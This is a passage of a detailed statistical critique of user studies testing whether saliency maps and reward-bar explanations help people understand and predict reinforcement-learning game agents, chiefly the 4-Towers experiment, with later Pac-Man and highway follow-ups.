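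Some of the altered inputs are still odd. The program removes a tank by blanking it out only in the image that marks tanks, so the images for health and allegiance still show something there. A large fort changed into a small one may keep more health than any small fort can have.

The larger problem is inferring the agent's strategy from what affects its estimates, and changing whole objects does not solve it. One of the methods Atrey and colleagues tested masks whole objects, and it did no better in Amidar. In 4-Towers, switching a fort from enemy to friend changes both whether it can hurt the tank and whether attacking it earns or loses points, so a bright spot on that map could reflect either. Each map also belongs to a single bar, while the agent's choice depends on the totals for all four actions. A change that raised every total by 20 points could produce bright maps without altering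 the decision.

The tutorial's comparison with eyeballs probably made overinterpretation more likely. The agent's networks take in the whole map at once, so it has no gaze to direct. A better way to test an idea such as "the agent targets healthy forts" would be to change the forts' health and see whether the agent picks a different target.

### Four rows of maps against one

Anderson and colleagues designed the experiment so that they could add or remove each explanation and measure its effect. In principle, the Everything group saw the Saliency and Rewards groups' explanations combined, but it also saw more maps than the Saliency group. The Saliency group had one row of five maps, for the action the agent chose, while the Everything group had four rows because its maps went with the reward bars.

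The researchers did this so that participants could match inputs to outputs. Extra rows would have made little sense to the Saliency group, who had no bars to connect them to. But if the Everything group did better or worse than the Saliency group, the cause could be the bars, the extra maps or the work of relating the two. Comparing the Everything group with the Rewards group has a similar weakness, since it measures the effect of a larger set of maps than the Saliency group saw.

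This matters most for whether two explanations together overload people. To allow for the difference, the researchers estimated how long the Everything group should have needed if each person read one, two, three or four rows. They did not track eye movements, so they could not tell how many rows people actually read.

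## 4-Towers results: describing how the agent decides

Anderson and colleagues scored each participant's final description of the agent against a rubric. Participants who saw both explanations scored clearly higher than those who saw none.

### How the researchers scored an answer

Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, read the answers and marked anything that seemed to show how a participant pictured the agent. Two researchers turned these notes into 18 codes, each for an idea or mistake that might appear in an answer. The larger group then decided how many points each code was worth, before anyone coded the full set of answers.

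An answer earned 100 points if it contained the four ideas that the designers wanted the agent to follow:

- The agent acts consistently (25 points).
- It tries to maximise its score (25 points).
- It attacks enemies rather than friends (25 points).
- It prefers targets that are large (12.5 points) and healthy (12.5 points).

Finer details and misconceptions raised or lowered the total. These are the main ones:

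| What the participant wrote about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It ignores enemy tanks, or does little to protect its friends | +10 |
| It is "paranoid" about living too long | +10 |
| It takes later rewards into account | +5 |
| It turns reckless when it is about to die | +5 |
| It has some goal other than its score, such as hitting the nearest object | −15 |
| It protects its own tank as much as possible | −15 |
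| It protects its friends | −5 |
| It goes for weak or small targets | −5 |
| A mistake about the rules or the explanations | −5 |
| Only particular decisions, with no attempt at a general rule | −2 |

Two researchers, one of them a designer of the agent, independently coded 20% of the answers. They agreed on 90.2% of the codes that either had applied, so one researcher coded the rest. The research team also tried other values for the bonuses and deductions, which made little difference to how the four groups compared.

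The top-scoring answer came from E23, who saw both explanations and said the agent worried about damaging its allies but cared little about its own health. According to E23, by the third decision the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction, because a weakened tank could stay alive only by attacking allies, which carried a massive penalty. The agent therefore decided to "always attack the largest base with the most health".

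Anderson and colleagues do not report E23's score, but the published weights allow a good estimate. The word "always" counts as describing a consistent policy (25), and mentioning the largest, healthiest base covers both halves of the fourth idea (25). E23 describes the agent as acting on point values, which counts under the rubric as implicitly saying that it maximises its score (25). Worry about allies counts as paranoia (10), and "in the long term" counts as looking ahead (5), for a total of 90. E23 does not explicitly state that the agent prefers to attack enemies, though the massive penalty for attacking allies implies it. A coder who accepts this would add 25 points, bringing the total to 115.

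That one judgement is worth more than the average difference between the group with both explanations and the group with none. The papers do not mention hiding participants' groups from the coders, and mentions of rewards or maps in an answer would often have revealed the group.

The rubric also measures agreement with the designers' intentions, but the agent did not always act as they intended. Participant C69 correctly predicted that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, but would have lost 5 points for writing in the final description that the agent goes for weak targets.

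### The size of the difference

The researchers compared the scores using analysis of variance, which produces a number, F, that grows as the differences between groups increase relative to the differences among people in the same group. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the one observed if the explanations made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

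| Comparison | F | p | Difference in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | F(1,59) = 8.37 | 0.005 | 23 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | F(1,122) = 6.45 | 0.012 | about 14 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | F(1,122) = 3.00 | 0.086 | 9 or 10 |

Anderson and colleagues describe the saliency result as marginally significant. They do not give the differences in points, so the last column is calculated from their figures. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) calls effect sizes the most important outcome of empirical studies, because a p-value alone does not tell readers how much an intervention helped.

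For the first comparison, the published analysis-of-variance table contains everything the calculation requires. The variance within the groups was 937.6, so the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation) was

$$\sqrt{937.6}\approx 30.6\text{ points}.$$

The sum of squares between the groups was 7,847. With 31 people in one group and 30 in the other, the difference $D$ between their averages follows from

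$$7847=\frac{31\times 30}{61}\,D^2,\qquad D\approx 22.7\text{ points}.$$

Dividing the difference by the spread gives the standardised effect size, $d\approx 0.74$, which is usually considered medium to large. The within-group sum of squares was 55,318, so the explanations account for $7847/(7847+55318)$, or about 12%, of the variance in scores.

A difference of 23 points is nearly the value of one of the four main ideas. But the groups' scores overlapped a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw both explanations would outscore a random person who saw none about 70% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 38 points.

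These calculations treat participants as independent, as the published tests do, but the researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, define the unit of analysis as the smallest thing that researchers can assign randomly and independently, which in this experiment was the session. If people in the same session tended to give similar answers, perhaps because they heard the same tutorial, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. The effect is probably modest, because participants worked separately and sat apart.

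### Were both explanations needed?

In the abstract of the 2019 paper, Anderson and colleagues go further than the first comparison, writing that both explanations "were needed to achieve a statistically significant improvement" over the control group. The 2020 article makes the same claim in slightly different words.

Read narrowly, this claim means that participants who saw only saliency maps or only reward bars did not do significantly better than the control group. Neither paper reports testing either comparison. Readers could easily take the claim more broadly, to mean that people need both explanations to understand the agent better. Even non-significant results from the missing tests would not have shown that people need both.

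Makin and Orban de Xivry include this inference among their ten mistakes. Two effects can be about the same size even if only one is significant, so researchers have to compare them directly. Suppose reward bars alone had raised scores by 10 points. With groups of this size and spread, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 8 points, so p would be about 0.2, which is not significant. The group with both explanations would still score 13 points higher than the group with reward bars alone, but comparing the two directly would give a p-value of about 0.1, so the experiment would not have shown that two explanations are better than one.

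The statistician Andrew Gelman uses almost the same numbers in a blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Results with p = 0.005 and p = 0.2 are only about one and a half standard errors apart, though most people regard the first as strong evidence and the second as none.

Anderson and colleagues did consider that people who saw both explanations might have benefited from only one of them. That is why they ran the other two comparisons, in which everyone who saw a given explanation is set against everyone who did not. They concluded that each explanation had its own strengths. However, the group that saw both is on the winning side of both comparisons, so a high score in that group alone could produce both results. Here are two sets of invented group averages:

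| Group | If each explanation helps by itself | If people need both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency maps | 59 | 50 |
| Reward bars | 64 | 55 |
| Both | 73 | 73 |

In both columns, people who saw reward bars average 14 points more than those who did not, people who saw saliency maps average 9 points more than those who did not, and the group with both averages 23 points more than the group with neither. The published tests are therefore consistent with either column. But a designer who showed people only the reward bars would get more than half of the benefit in the first column and very little in the second.

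To tell these cases apart, researchers test for an interaction, which here means checking whether saliency maps help people more if they also have reward bars. The papers report no such test, which is a common omission. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* reviewed studies that could have tested whether a treatment affects males and females differently, and found that only 29% tested for the interaction. The rest most often just noted that the effect was significant in one sex and not in the other.

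An interaction test might not have settled the question. If scores were equally spread out in all four groups, the interaction would have to be about 22 points to reach significance, and in the second column it is only 18. So 124 participants might have been too few to detect a real need for both explanations. The Everything group's extra saliency maps could also have caused an interaction.

The researchers did not correct the description-score tests for multiple comparisons either. Running more tests makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, the main result becomes 0.016 and the reward-bar result 0.037, so both remain significant. The researchers could also have compared five other pairs of groups. If those are counted too, the main result is still just significant at 0.042, but the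 reward-bar result rises to 0.098 and is no longer significant.

The finding that people described the agent better after seeing both explanations is thus reasonably solid. It is still unclear whether one explanation would have done nearly as well.

### What people learned from each explanation

The clearest difference concerned the agent's goal. Of the people who saw reward bars, 36 (58%) wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, compared with 10 (16%) of those who did not see them. This idea is worth 25 points, so it accounts for about 10 of the roughly 14 points that separated the two groups on average.

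Some of these answers accurately described how the agent chooses. E14, for example, wrote that it adds the costs and rewards into an overall value and takes the action with the greatest one. But the bars show rewards and their totals, so people who saw them may have been more likely to mention points. Everyone could see the running score, and some people in the other groups may have thought the agent's goal too obvious to write down. Most of the measured benefit of reward bars comes from one fairly basic idea, and it is hard to know how many people learned it from the bars.

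The evidence that reward bars helped people realise that the agent takes *future* points into account is much weaker. Nine of the thirteen people who wrote this had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would still occur about one time in eight.

Reward bars also revealed the agent's "paranoia" about hitting friends. Because the agent learned with SARSA, its estimates still included the penalties for randomly attacking friends while exploring.

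David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook describes the same effect in *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, using a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. The best route may pass close to the stairs, but a robot that sometimes moves at random could fall, so with SARSA it learns to stay away. In a small numerical example, the best first move is worth 23.28 under Q-learning, which ignores the random steps. Under SARSA, the same move is worth 13.95 if the agent acts randomly 10% of the time and 7.90 if it acts randomly 20% of the time. At 20%, the agent prefers a different move, so the pessimism can change what an agent does as well as what it predicts.

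Some participants thought the paranoia affected the 4-Towers agent's choices too. E23 thought the agent attacked strong targets partly so that it would die before it had to hurt its friends. Another participant suggested the agent was afraid of getting a map with four friendly forts, where it could do a lot of damage to its own side.

Only eight of the 124 participants described the paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is very unlikely to be chance, but it is expected, because the flaw is in the numbers that the bars display and people without bars had almost no way to notice it. It matters more that 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars did not mention it. Some may have noticed it and left it out, since the question asked how the agent works and not what is wrong with it. The researchers credit the Rewards group with the most insight into ideas such as paranoia, but they don't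 say how many of the eight were in that group. They label the participant who worried about four friendly forts as a member of the Rewards group in one paper and of the Everything group in the other.

Saliency maps also seemed to help people notice that the agent tended to go on what the researchers call "suicide" missions when its health was low near the end of a task. This makes sense for an agent that maximises its score, because there is no benefit in saving the health of a tank that is about to die. Participant S74 wrote that if the agent could not destroy anything, it would throw itself at whatever target let it do the most damage.

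Fifteen people described this behaviour, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. As with future points, a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in eight if the maps made no difference. The researchers also chose these four ideas from the 18 codes because they showed interesting differences between the groups, which makes it more likely that the split arose by chance. People could see the reckless attacks in the game itself, so it isn't obvious what the maps would have added.

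### Gaming and engineering experience

People with more experience of strategy games tended to give better descriptions, but only among those who had not seen reward bars. The table gives the correlations with description scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Group | At least 10 hours of strategy games | Engineering student |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Saliency | 0.31 | 0.10 |
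| Rewards | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Everything | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| All participants | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Perhaps experienced players can already guess that an agent trades present gains for later ones, while reward bars show this to everyone. If so, the bars would most help people who have never played such games. The researchers did not test this directly. A rough calculation from the correlations suggests that a gap this large between people with and without bars would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

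However, only five participants in the control group and four in the Everything group lacked gaming experience. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that a single extreme value can inflate a correlation, and one or two unusual answers from these participants could change the figures considerably.

The Everything group had a much larger share of engineers than the control group, but this appears to explain little of its 23-point lead. Its engineers scored slightly lower than its other members. Even if engineering had helped everyone as much as it appears to have helped people in the control group, the imbalance would explain only about 4 of the 23 points.

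## 4-Towers results: predicting the next move, and the cost of two explanations

The Everything group, which saw both saliency maps and reward bars, described the agent better than the Control group, which saw neither. But it did not reliably predict the agent's moves any better. Participants predicted 14 decisions and scored one point for each correct prediction. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and so did the groups' ranking.

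### Accuracy by decision point

The table shows the main patterns that Anderson and colleagues describe. They single out nothing in particular about points 1, 8 and 14.

| Decision points | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2, 13 | At least 75% of the Control group were right |
| 3 | At least 75% of the Control group were right, and both groups with reward bars did better |
| 5 | Nearly everyone was right, because there was only one enemy |
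| 4, 7 | No group got above 25%, but both groups with reward bars did better than the others |
| 6, 9, 11 | The Control group did best and the Everything group did worst |
| 10, 12 | No group got above 25%, but the Everything group did best |

No group was the most accurate at every decision point. The Saliency group was the most accurate at five, and one of the groups with reward bars was the most accurate at another five (3, 4, 7, 10 and 12).

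Many of these leads may be due to chance. Each group had about 31 people, so one person's answer changes the group's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. When accuracy is near 50%, a gap between two groups at a single decision has to be about 25 points to be statistically significant.

The results at points 6, 9 and 11 are the most striking, because the people with the most information did worst and the people with the least did best. But if the explanations made no difference, this exact pattern would still turn up at three or more of the 14 points about one time in ten. (This rough calculation treats the decisions as independent and ignores ties.)

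Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group got better with practice. However, people may have been learning while the questions got harder, because everyone saw the same decisions in the same order, with three of the easiest early (2, 3 and 5) and two of the hardest late (10 and 12). Checking whether the groups with explanations improved relative to the Control group during the session would be more informative, but the researchers do not report this.

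They also do not report each group's overall accuracy or test whether it differed between groups. In their 2021 retrospective on the experiment, Dodge and colleagues write that reward bars helped prediction more than saliency maps did, though every group's results were highly inconsistent. The 2020 article says only that it is unclear whether the bars helped. The published results therefore show no reliable gain, but they do not rule out a small one.

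Experience with strategy games barely correlated with prediction scores, either across all participants (0.05) or in the Control group (0.09), where experienced players had given better descriptions. The choice of decisions may partly explain this. Four of the 14 were easy even without explanations (2, 3, 5 and 13), and most people in every group got another four wrong (4, 7, 10 and 12). That left only six decisions that could do much to distinguish people who understood the agent well from those who did not.

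### Health as a guide to the next target

At point 6, C69, from the Control group, correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, in the second quadrant. E38, from the Everything group, expected it to attack a healthier enemy in the fourth quadrant.

Anderson and colleagues use E38 as an example of someone trying to account for all the information they had seen. That may be right, but E38 also had a definite rule, that the agent prefers healthy targets. This rule earned marks in the description rubric but was a handicap at point 6. The Control group may have done better there because fewer of its members had learned the rule, even if nobody in the Everything group felt overwhelmed.

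C69's rule was no more reliable. At point 10 the map had three large forts, and R94, from the Rewards group, expected the agent to attack the one with the lowest health. The agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest, and it did the same among similar enemies at point 12.

All 32 people in the Rewards group got point 10 wrong. If each had picked one of the four quadrants at random, the chance of this would be about one in 10,000, so they were evidently following rules that seemed sensible but led them to the wrong forts. Anderson and colleagues use 25% as the benchmark for guessing, which is rather low for this map, because anyone who realised that the agent would attack one of the three similar enemies had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

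E71, from the Everything group, got point 10 right, reasoning that the agent would pay more attention to its own tank's health and so settle for a target that was worth enough points but did less damage. In their 2019 paper, Anderson and colleagues write that the agent's own health was key to this decision and that people needed saliency maps to see it. In the 2020 article, they say only that the agent's health might have been key. Even with the maps, at most seven of the 30 people in the Everything group got point 10 right, and the Saliency group also scored no better than 25%.

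### Enemy tanks

The best evidence that an explanation helped with prediction comes from points 3, 4 and 7, the only decisions with an enemy tank on the map. At point 3 the tank was the only enemy, so the agent attacked it, as most people expected. At points 4 and 7 the agent attacked one of the other enemies instead of the tank.

Many participants thought the agent would attack the tank at point 4. S18 chose the tank because it had the lowest health of the enemies, and S25 because it was the greatest threat to the agent's friends. About one of the tank decisions, S42 wrote that "before attacking you need to save your territory first." A person might well play this way, but the agent's reward types did not include tanks, and nobody could have worked that out from the rules.

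The reward bars gave people a chance to notice which target would bring the agent more points. R94 correctly predicted the agent's choice at point 4, reasoning that destroying an enemy fort would bring more points than destroying a tank. The 2020 article also quotes R93 as getting point 4 right, but R93 reasoned that the agent had to remove the tank because it would destroy a friendly city. That reasoning supports attacking the tank, which would have been the wrong answer.

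The figures for point 4 are also inconsistent. Both papers report that 77% of participants got it wrong, which would leave about 28 who got it right, but they also report that 19 (15%) got it right. The figures would be consistent if about ten people gave no answer, though Anderson and colleagues do not mention missing answers.

Of the 19, 13 (68%) had seen reward bars. That is 21% of the 62 people with bars, compared with 6 (10%) of the 62 without. If the bars made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about one time in fifteen. The results for all three tank decisions are more persuasive. By chance, the two groups with bars would take the top two places at all three only about one time in 200. This calculation overstates the evidence because the same people made all three predictions and the researchers noticed the pattern after looking at the results. Knowing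 that the agent ignores tanks also would not have helped anyone predict its move at point 3, where it attacked one.

Even with reward bars, about four in five people got point 4 wrong. The bars seem to have helped only a minority notice a real quirk of the agent.

### How people made their predictions

The researchers sorted participants' reasons for their predictions into six kinds, and one answer could contain several. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on more than 80% of the codes, then one coded the rest. The table shows the average number of times each participant used each kind of reason over the 14 decisions.

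| Reason | Control | Saliency | Rewards | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current state of the game | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Something the agent did earlier | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Something in an earlier explanation | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| What the next explanation would look like | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| The agent is random or has no good reason | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| What the participant would do | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

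In every group, participants based most of their predictions on what was on the map, such as the health of a fort. Hardly anyone described the agent as random, although participant S87 gave up at one point and called it "rogue and insane".

More surprisingly, many people predicted the agent's action by first predicting its explanation. R93, for example, chose an object because it would provide the most damage rewards and the most destruction rewards, two of the bars that would appear after the agent moved. People in the Rewards and Everything groups did this more than three times as often as people in the Saliency group. The three groups differed significantly (F(2, 57.1) = 11.19, p = 0.00005), and the Rewards and Everything groups were each nearly one standard deviation above the Saliency group.

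In the Everything group, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only the reward bars. Only two people, E71 and E39, imagined both bars and saliency maps. E71 imagined the agent using one of the maps to check whether each object was a friend or an enemy, then using the bars to destroy the one with the highest value. E39 thought the agent would go for a large target to get higher bonuses, and would pay more attention to size than to health.

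The researchers may have missed some cases where participants imagined a saliency map. S61 justified a prediction by saying the target was a small enemy fort with fairly low health. The researchers counted this as a reason based on the state of the game, but size and health each had their own saliency map, so S61 could have been picturing those. References to reward bars are much easier to recognise, because people talk about points.

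Imagining the bars should in principle predict the agent well, since it always picks the action with the largest total. But this requires estimating six kinds of reward for each of four actions, including rewards on maps that nobody has seen yet. R93 seems to have thought mainly about the reward from the target itself. Someone who reasoned this way in the earlier made-up example of the two forts would wrongly expect the tank to attack the large one.

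People who thought about the bars also seem to have paid less attention to the game. The groups differed significantly in how often they cited the game's current state (F(3,120) = 6.05, p = 0.0007), and the Rewards group cited it least. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.117). The published counts for individual decisions probably contain a copying error, because the Control and Saliency figures are identical at ten decisions in a row and the Saliency counts do not add up to that group's published average. The Rewards group's counts do match its average, so its lower figure does not depend on the error.

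Anderson and colleagues suggest that the screen layout may have contributed. Design textbooks recommend putting related information close together, but the bars were some distance from the map, and people in the Rewards group may have spent too much of their limited time looking at them. Looking at the bars could only have caused wrong predictions indirectly, because participants made each prediction before the bars for that decision appeared. The two groups with bars did best at the tank decisions, so citing the game less often did not always hurt.

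### Mental effort and time

Anderson and colleagues report statistical tests for two of the six dimensions on the NASA workload questionnaire, mental demand and time pressure.

The researchers compared the mental demand reported by the 62 people who had seen reward bars with that reported by the 31 in the Saliency group. They left out the Control group because they wanted to measure the demands of the explanations, not of the game. The people who had seen bars reported significantly higher mental demand (t(90) = 2.73, p = 0.007). The effect size (Hedges' g) was 0.54, so the averages were about half a standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen person who had seen bars would report higher demand than a randomly chosen person from the Saliency group about 65% of the time.

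The researchers chose this comparison after a plot of the ratings suggested that bars made the task more demanding, so the p-value is somewhat weaker evidence. Nearly half of the people who saw bars were in the Everything group, which also saw four rows of saliency maps, so the bars may not account for all of the extra demand. Some of that demand may also have been useful effort spent understanding the agent.

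For time pressure, Anderson and colleagues asked whether two explanations cost more together than the sum of their separate costs. If $\mu_C$, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_R$ are the average ratings in the Control, Saliency and Rewards groups, the expected average for the Everything group is

$$\hat\mu_E=\mu_C+(\mu_S-\mu_C)+(\mu_R-\mu_C)=\mu_S+\mu_R-\mu_C.$$

If the Control group's average rating were 5, the Saliency group's 6 and the Rewards group's 7, the maps would add 1 and the bars 2, so the Everything group should average 8. In the experiment, the Everything group's average was significantly higher than the expected one (t(29) = 2.29, p = 0.015, d = 0.59).

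The Everything group reported more time pressure than the groups with one explanation, but the evidence that two explanations together add more time pressure than the sum of what each adds alone is weak. The p-value is for a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that the actual average is higher than expected. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.03. More importantly, the test appears to treat the expected average as an exact number, although it is calculated from the average ratings of three other groups, each of which is uncertain. If the ratings were about equally spread out in all four groups, accounting for this would roughly double the standard error, lowering t to about 1.2 and raising p to about 0.25.

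The researchers did the same calculation with the time people took. At every one of the 14 decisions, the Everything group took longer than the Control group's time plus the extra time that saliency maps and reward bars each added. The Everything group also ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4%), compared with 10 (less than 1%) in the other three groups combined.

The calculation assumes that people in the Everything group read only one row of saliency maps, like the Saliency group, though they had four. As an invented example, suppose the Control group takes 2 minutes, the Saliency group 3.5 and the Rewards group 3. With one row of maps, the Everything group should take 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 minutes, so if it takes 6 minutes, 1.5 minutes are unexplained. But if people read two rows, the expected time is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 minutes, which accounts for the whole difference. Anderson and colleagues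 therefore also show estimates for two, three and four rows.

Some participants found the combination hard to use. E39 said that using the maps and bars to work out what mattered most was "confusing all around". E39 was also one of the two people who tried to picture both explanations when making a prediction.

### Why prediction gained so little

Overload cannot be the main reason, because the Saliency and Rewards groups had only one explanation each and still did not consistently predict better than the Control group. Overload might still explain why the Everything group did so badly at points 6, 9 and 11, as Anderson and colleagues interpret it, but this group also did best at points 10 and 12, which were among the hardest. People saw only the map and the score when they made a prediction, so any overload must have come from trying to apply what they remembered of earlier explanations,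 or from getting tired.

Two explanations can work better together than alone. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) paired reward bars with a display of what would have happened if a simulated car had taken its second-best action. People who saw both identified the agent's driving preferences better than people who saw only one. The researchers showed only four situations because they had found in pilot studies that showing more increased cognitive load. Participants had to identify preferences rather than predict the next action, so the experiment is closer to the description task in 4-Towers than to the prediction task.

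If the Everything group was overloaded, the cause could be its larger set of saliency maps rather than the combination of maps and reward bars. A fifth group with reward bars and only one row of maps would have helped to distinguish these causes.

A more general problem is that people had to apply an explanation of one decision to a different one. They could know why the agent attacked one fort without knowing how it would weigh three others when its own health was lower. The reasons people gave suggest that they seldom applied explanations directly. On average, those in the groups with explanations cited an earlier explanation for only about one of their 14 predictions. They may have used what they had learned without mentioning it, and they also needed to have seen earlier bars to imagine the next set.

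Saliency maps may be especially hard to use this way. Atrey and colleagues found that the explanations people derive from them are often subjective and impossible to falsify. For example, a bright spot on the health map is consistent with a preference for either strong or weak forts.

Explanations can greatly improve prediction under other conditions. In an experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's run and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation in ordinary language, checked it for mistakes and predicted the action again. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high with the researchers' explanations as with two other kinds of generated explanation or none. The researchers' explanations did not differ significantly from ones written by human experts.

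These participants read the explanation immediately before predicting the same action again, so they did not have to apply anything from an earlier decision. This supports the idea that applying old explanations to new situations was a large part of the difficulty in 4-Towers, but does not prove it, because the agents, tasks and explanation formats all differed. To test the idea, researchers could show people the bars for one 4-Towers map and then ask about a map that differs in only one respect, such as the health of a single fort.

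Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging easy, difficult and counterintuitive decisions together would make the effects cancel out. That would happen if explanations helped with some decisions and hurt with others. But chance would also make the leading group change from decision to decision. Testing whether the differences between groups depend on the decision, using all 1,736 predictions, could distinguish these possibilities. Anderson and colleagues report no such test and rely on participants' comments instead. The comments are good evidence of a real effect at the tank decisions, but weaker evidence at points 6, 9 and 11.

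The scoring may also have hidden some understanding. A participant who picked the action the agent ranked a close second got zero, the same as one who expected it to attack a friend. At point 10, a participant who realised the agent was weighing points against damage could easily have chosen the wrong one of three similar forts. The system recorded every object people clicked on, and the agent had a Q-value for every action, so the researchers could have given partial credit for good second choices. Later researchers used graded scores with other games.

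Dodge and colleagues speculated that people may struggle to form a coherent mental model of an agent that has no coherent model of its own. The 4-Towers agent is model-free, so its bars show a forecast of points but not the events that would produce them. The experiment could not test this speculation because everyone watched the same agent. The group built a different kind of agent for its next studies, partly to investigate it.

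### Explanations on demand

Anderson and colleagues propose that people should be able to ask for explanations when they want them. At points 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least three-quarters of the Control group predicted correctly without any help, and an explanation might only have hindered them. But people differ in which decisions they find easy, so explanations on request could give more information to those who need it without overwhelming the rest. People could also choose the kind of explanation that suits the situation, such as reward bars when the agent seems to be ignoring a tank.

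They also recommend treating everything on the screen as part of the explanation, because people in every group relied heavily on the state of the game. A designer following this advice would consider how the map and the bars work together, rather than assume that people learn only from the bars.

When explanations are available on demand, people have to know when they need one. S18 and S25 had clear reasons for expecting the agent to attack the tank at point 4, and might not have asked for help beforehand. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding did not track their accuracy. Asking for a prediction first could help, because people who predict wrongly have an obvious reason to look at the explanation.

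The 4-Towers experiment did not test the proposal, since everyone in a group saw the same explanations after every decision. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) describes a later study that partly tested it. Participants ranked agents that played a four-in-a-row game and could choose which of three displays of the agents' scores to look at.

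## The same explanation types in other games

In 4-Towers, saliency maps and reward bars together improved people's descriptions of the agent but did not reliably improve their predictions. Researchers have since tried both in other games, usually Pac-Man, and often alongside other explanations. Reward bars again helped people work out an agent's goals. Saliency maps helped little, and adding a second explanation to a good one helped only sometimes.

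### Saliency maps and video summaries

A saliency map or a set of reward bars explains one decision, so somebody has to choose which decisions to explain. With a video policy summary, that choice is the explanation. The summary consists of a few short clips of the agent playing, picked to give an idea of its whole policy. A program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picks the clips automatically by looking for states in which the agent's choice matters most. For Pac-Man, it measures the importance of a state $s$ by the gap between the two highest Q-values:

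$$I(s)=Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2),$$

where $a_1$ is the agent's best action and $a_2$ its second best. If these were worth 50 and 48 points, the state would score only 2. If they were worth 50 and 10, it would score 40 and have a much better chance of appearing in the summary. The program also skips states that closely resemble ones it has already picked.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps make such summaries more useful. They recruited 133 people online to watch three agents play Pac-Man, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. One agent learned from the ordinary score. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time. The third received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it.

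Each summary had five clips. Two groups saw clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two saw clips from random moments in the agent's games. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map drawn in green over the video.

Participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. For the power-pill agent, they gained a point for picking power pills or Pac-Man and lost a point for picking anything else. They then compared the agents two at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they chose the better scorer.

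| Task | Random clips | Random clips and maps | Picked clips | Picked clips and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking important objects (average points) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Choosing the better agent (correct) | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Most of the benefit came from the choice of clips. Selected clips raised the object score without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also helped people choose the better agent, but the effect was significant only without the maps (p = 0.014, versus p = 0.18 with them). The maps did not significantly improve performance on any task.

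The maps' benefit came close to statistical significance on two measures. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062). Among people who saw picked clips, those with maps wrote better descriptions, averaging 2.13 points against 1.50 (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues compare the result for descriptions with the one for saliency maps in 4-Towers, where p was 0.086. But they tested only whether the maps raised scores. The usual two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.12 for choosing the better agent and 0.18 for descriptions. They would also give about 0.07 for the drop in the object score from 1.5 to 0.73 when people saw maps with random clips. None of this evidence is strong, but the evidence that maps hurt on one measure is a little stronger than the evidence that they helped on the other two.

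Many participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their reasons mentioned the green highlighting, which was hard to follow on a moving picture. In pilot tests, one agent's highlighting was spread over a wide area because the agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought it was a good agent because it seemed to be considering more information. The maps also did not distinguish well between actions, so people could not use them to see why Pac-Man turned left instead of right.

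People who saw them did write more often that the agents relied on the area immediately around Pac-Man. The selected clips revealed the agents' goals better.

Huber and colleagues point out that researchers who test explanations of single decisions usually choose the decisions themselves, and that this choice may have a large effect. In 4-Towers, the Control group watched the same hand-picked decisions as everyone else. That group may have learned a lot from the selection alone, leaving less for the explanations to add.

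### Reward bars and a second explanation

Some of the same researchers then replaced the saliency maps with reward bars (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*). They ran one experiment with 127 people and a simulated highway, and another with 159 people and Pac-Man. In each game, they trained several agents with different rewards. One driver, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane.

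For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them. As in the earlier experiment, there were four groups, which saw either selected or random scenes, with or without reward bars.

Most of the benefit came from the bars. In both games, each group with bars did significantly better than each group without them (p between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway, and below 0.001 in Pac-Man). Without bars, picking the scenes helped in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway. With bars, it made no significant difference to overall scores in either game.

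Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination does help when an agent's preferences are close. Their evidence comes from two cases:

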